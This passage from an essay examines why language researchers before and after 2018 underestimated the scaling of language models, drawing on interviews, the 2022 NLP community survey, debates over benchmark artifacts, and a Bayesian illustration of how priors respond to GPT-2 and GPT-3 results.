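In a later interview study, Gururaja and colleagues describe a cycle in which a new method first produces a rush of papers applying it to every task, and then a slower period of looking for its flaws and for alternatives. Most interviewees regarded the rush as low-status work, and one called it "land grab stuff". They disagreed about the status of scaling. Some gave it low status too, because they thought it was a reliable recipe and fairly easy with the right hardware. A minority respected it more, saying that it took serious engineering and produced surprising results. Several said that a typical paper has to beat the previous best score by a couple of points, and that reviewers accept such a gain as enough justification for the paper.

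Academics also had trouble affording large experiments. One interviewee worried about "an upper class of AI" whose models everyone else would have to build on. Researchers at large companies felt short of computing power too, though presumably at a different level.

All of this explains what people worked on better than what they believed, because a person can expect scaling to succeed and still find it dull. Julian Michael told Quanta that he saw larger models beating every benchmark but did not find this inherently interesting. In the 2022 survey, 82% of respondents expected industry to produce the most widely cited work of the next ten years, while 72% thought the field focused too much on scale.

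If incentives shaped beliefs, researchers in companies should have been much more enthusiastic about scaling than academics. Michael and colleagues found no strong correlation between any background characteristic and any opinion. The largest, 0.25, was between working in industry and denying that private firms had too much influence. But most industry respondents were expected to publish, so they faced some of the same incentives as academics.

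The field's incentives probably lowered expectations indirectly, by contributing to the shortage of evidence in 2018. Comparing three sizes of GPT-1 without fine-tuning would have cost little by industry standards, but a paper that reported poor scores at every size would have been hard to publish.

### Distrust of high scores

In 2015 Julian Michael attended a panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), a set of pronoun puzzles that were supposed to require common sense. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, he recalls that someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who helped develop the test, what it would mean if a statistical system passed, and she replied, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was."

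Her reply proved perceptive, since researchers later found artifacts in the schemas. By 2018, researchers had learned the same lesson from other datasets. Lea Frermann told Kamper and colleagues about systems for answering questions about pictures that had learned that the answer to "how many?" is usually two, and failed when a picture showed three horses. The Gradient's *NLP's generalization problem, and how researchers are tackling it* describes state-of-the-art systems as "brittle and spurious", citing the hypothesis-only experiments among others.

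If researchers distrust every good result, they can't learn anything from success. Bender and Koller advise that if a system agrees with the labels more often than human annotators agree with each other, "the task probably has statistical artifacts that do not represent meaning". That was often true around 2020, but a model that understood language better than the annotators could also score this high. Michael made a similar point about Morgenstern's reply, saying that it is reasonable to be suspicious of any one result, but that no evidence can persuade a person who always responds this way.

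Researchers also kept discussing old failures, as Bowman complained in his paper on underclaiming. When he checked a second conference, from late 2021, the typical paper on the weaknesses of pretrained models was still studying a model that was two years old.

Distrust of benchmark results probably did more to slow researchers down between 2019 and 2021 than to shape their expectations before that. The hypothesis-only papers had appeared by 2018, but HANS, HellaSwag and the balanced argument test, which did the most damage to BERT's reputation, all date from 2019. Researchers also reacted differently to this distrust. Bowman co-wrote the paper that exposed the artifacts in his own dataset, and became one of the first academics to take scaling seriously after watching scores on a leaderboard. Potts was suspicious of GPT-3 and responded by testing it.

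### Reinforcement learning and agents

People who thought about general AI paid much attention to games and simulated worlds. Sutskever's February 2018 lecture was mostly about self-play, and the Indaba panel discussed agents that explore an environment for rewards. Some of this enthusiasm had reached language research. Søgaard told Kamper and colleagues that the field had spent "way too many hours" on reinforcement learning algorithms that it understood poorly at the time.

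If this explanation is right, people who followed general AI closely should have been surprised by language models in particular. Irpan partly fits this pattern. In 2020, he wrote that over the previous five years deep reinforcement learning had improved a little faster than he expected and unsupervised learning much faster. But he had not favored reinforcement learning as the route to general AI. He had long agreed that learning without labels was the right approach, though he had watched it produce disappointing results for years.

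The 2022 survey doesn't separate views on language modelling from views on reinforcement learning, because its statement about recent steps towards general AI gave both as examples. The explanation also doesn't apply to most language researchers, who rarely thought about general AI and so didn't need a rival theory of where it would come from. It may explain a good deal about OpenAI and DeepMind, where people did think about general AI, but there are too few dated statements from either company to tell.

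### Two communities

Bowman told Quanta that the industry researchers who did much of the early work on scaling had never been closely involved in academic language research. Academics saw them as outsiders, and the two groups came to understand events differently because they did not talk much. A hint of this divide appeared in 2018, when Kamper and colleagues asked what had led the field in the wrong direction and Felix Hill named a fear of anyone who was not "a language person".

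Contact between Google researchers and academics did not necessarily change the academics' views. Ellie Pavlick remembers a Google workshop in New York where Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the Transformer's inventors, presented it to academics. He stressed how little the design owed to any insight about language, and how well it worked anyway. According to Pavlick, everyone's main takeaway was "This is all just hacks."

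The survey is a more systematic check, because Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many of their peers would agree with each statement.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important language problem | 17% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |
| Text-only tests can measure how well a model understands language | 36% | 47% |
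| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring disciplines | 82% | 53% |

The 30-point error on scaling was the largest in the survey. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling did not reflect what most of the field thought.

But some of the error may come from the way people guessed. Respondents chose one of five ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. Someone with no idea will tend to pick the middle range. Wherever the true figure in the table is far from 50%, the average guess is closer to 50%, whether the statement favours scaling or opposes it. This tendency would produce a large error on any very unpopular statement.

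The sample also leans towards people who follow the public discussion, since more than a third of respondents heard about the survey on Twitter. It overrepresents the United States, where 58% of respondents worked, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association.

Still, the guesses show that by 2022 language researchers had heard plenty about scaling. They thought almost half of their colleagues believed in it, though most did not believe in it themselves. Liam Dugan, then starting his doctorate, told Quanta that he read the survey at his first conference and thought there was a "completely crazy side" that expected scaling to bring general intelligence. He knew about the idea when he dismissed those people, but a lack of conversation may explain why he took them for cranks. For 2018, the explanation rests on little more than Bowman's memory and one remark by Hill.

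### Failing to predict and failing to give a fair chance

If one researcher in late 2018 gave the general-capability reading a 10% chance of being right and another gave it 0.1%, both would have said no when asked whether they expected it to be right.

The difference appears when evidence arrives. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a new result are the odds before it, multiplied by how much more likely the result is if the claim is true:

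$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{false})}$$

Suppose GPT-2's improvement across four model sizes was five times as likely if the general-capability reading was right as if it was wrong, and GPT-3's results, given GPT-2's, were ten times as likely. These numbers are invented but not outlandish.

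| | Late 2018 | After GPT-2 | After GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 10% | 36% | 85% |
| Second researcher | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |

The first researcher's view was reasonable in 2018, and the results available by the summer of 2020 would have nearly convinced them. The second would have seen the same results and still thought people who expected general capability were a little odd.

It is hard to say which of the two was more typical of language researchers, because hardly anyone wrote down a probability. The 2022 survey doesn't settle the question, because Michael and colleagues told respondents to pick a side even if they had only a slight preference. If every respondent had given the statement about scaling a 40% chance, none would have agreed with it. Apart from the 17% who agreed, respondents could have thought the idea fairly likely or absurd.

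The idea's low status was not a reason to doubt it. Thin evidence and a history of methods that became popular and then faded justify giving general capability a probability of roughly 10%, but not 0.1%, because several earlier changes of method had transformed the field. Bender and Koller's argument would justify a probability near zero only if it showed that text-only training limits what a model can do, which it doesn't.

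The clearest mistakes were flat statements that something could not happen. Bowman remembers a background assumption, in the years after BERT, that "Transformers aren't going to get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs". Nobody had evidence for that, and BERT's developers had shown accuracy rising with every increase in model size, with no sign of leveling off. Mikel Artetxe had objected to this sort of confidence in his 2018 answers to Kamper and colleagues, writing that he disliked "categorical claims on how our solutions need to be" from people who used them to discredit other researchers.

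Irpan is one of the few researchers who published numerical forecasts both before and after the 2018 results. In 2015 he gave general AI, which he defines as matching people at almost all economically valuable work, a 10% chance of arriving by 2045, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. In 2020 he moved the 10% date to 2035 and the 50% date to 2045, and kept the 90% date at 2070. He explained part of the change under the heading "I Should Have Been More Uncertain". Machine learning had surprised him more often than it should have, in both directions, so he widened the period between his 10% and 90% dates from 25 years to 35.
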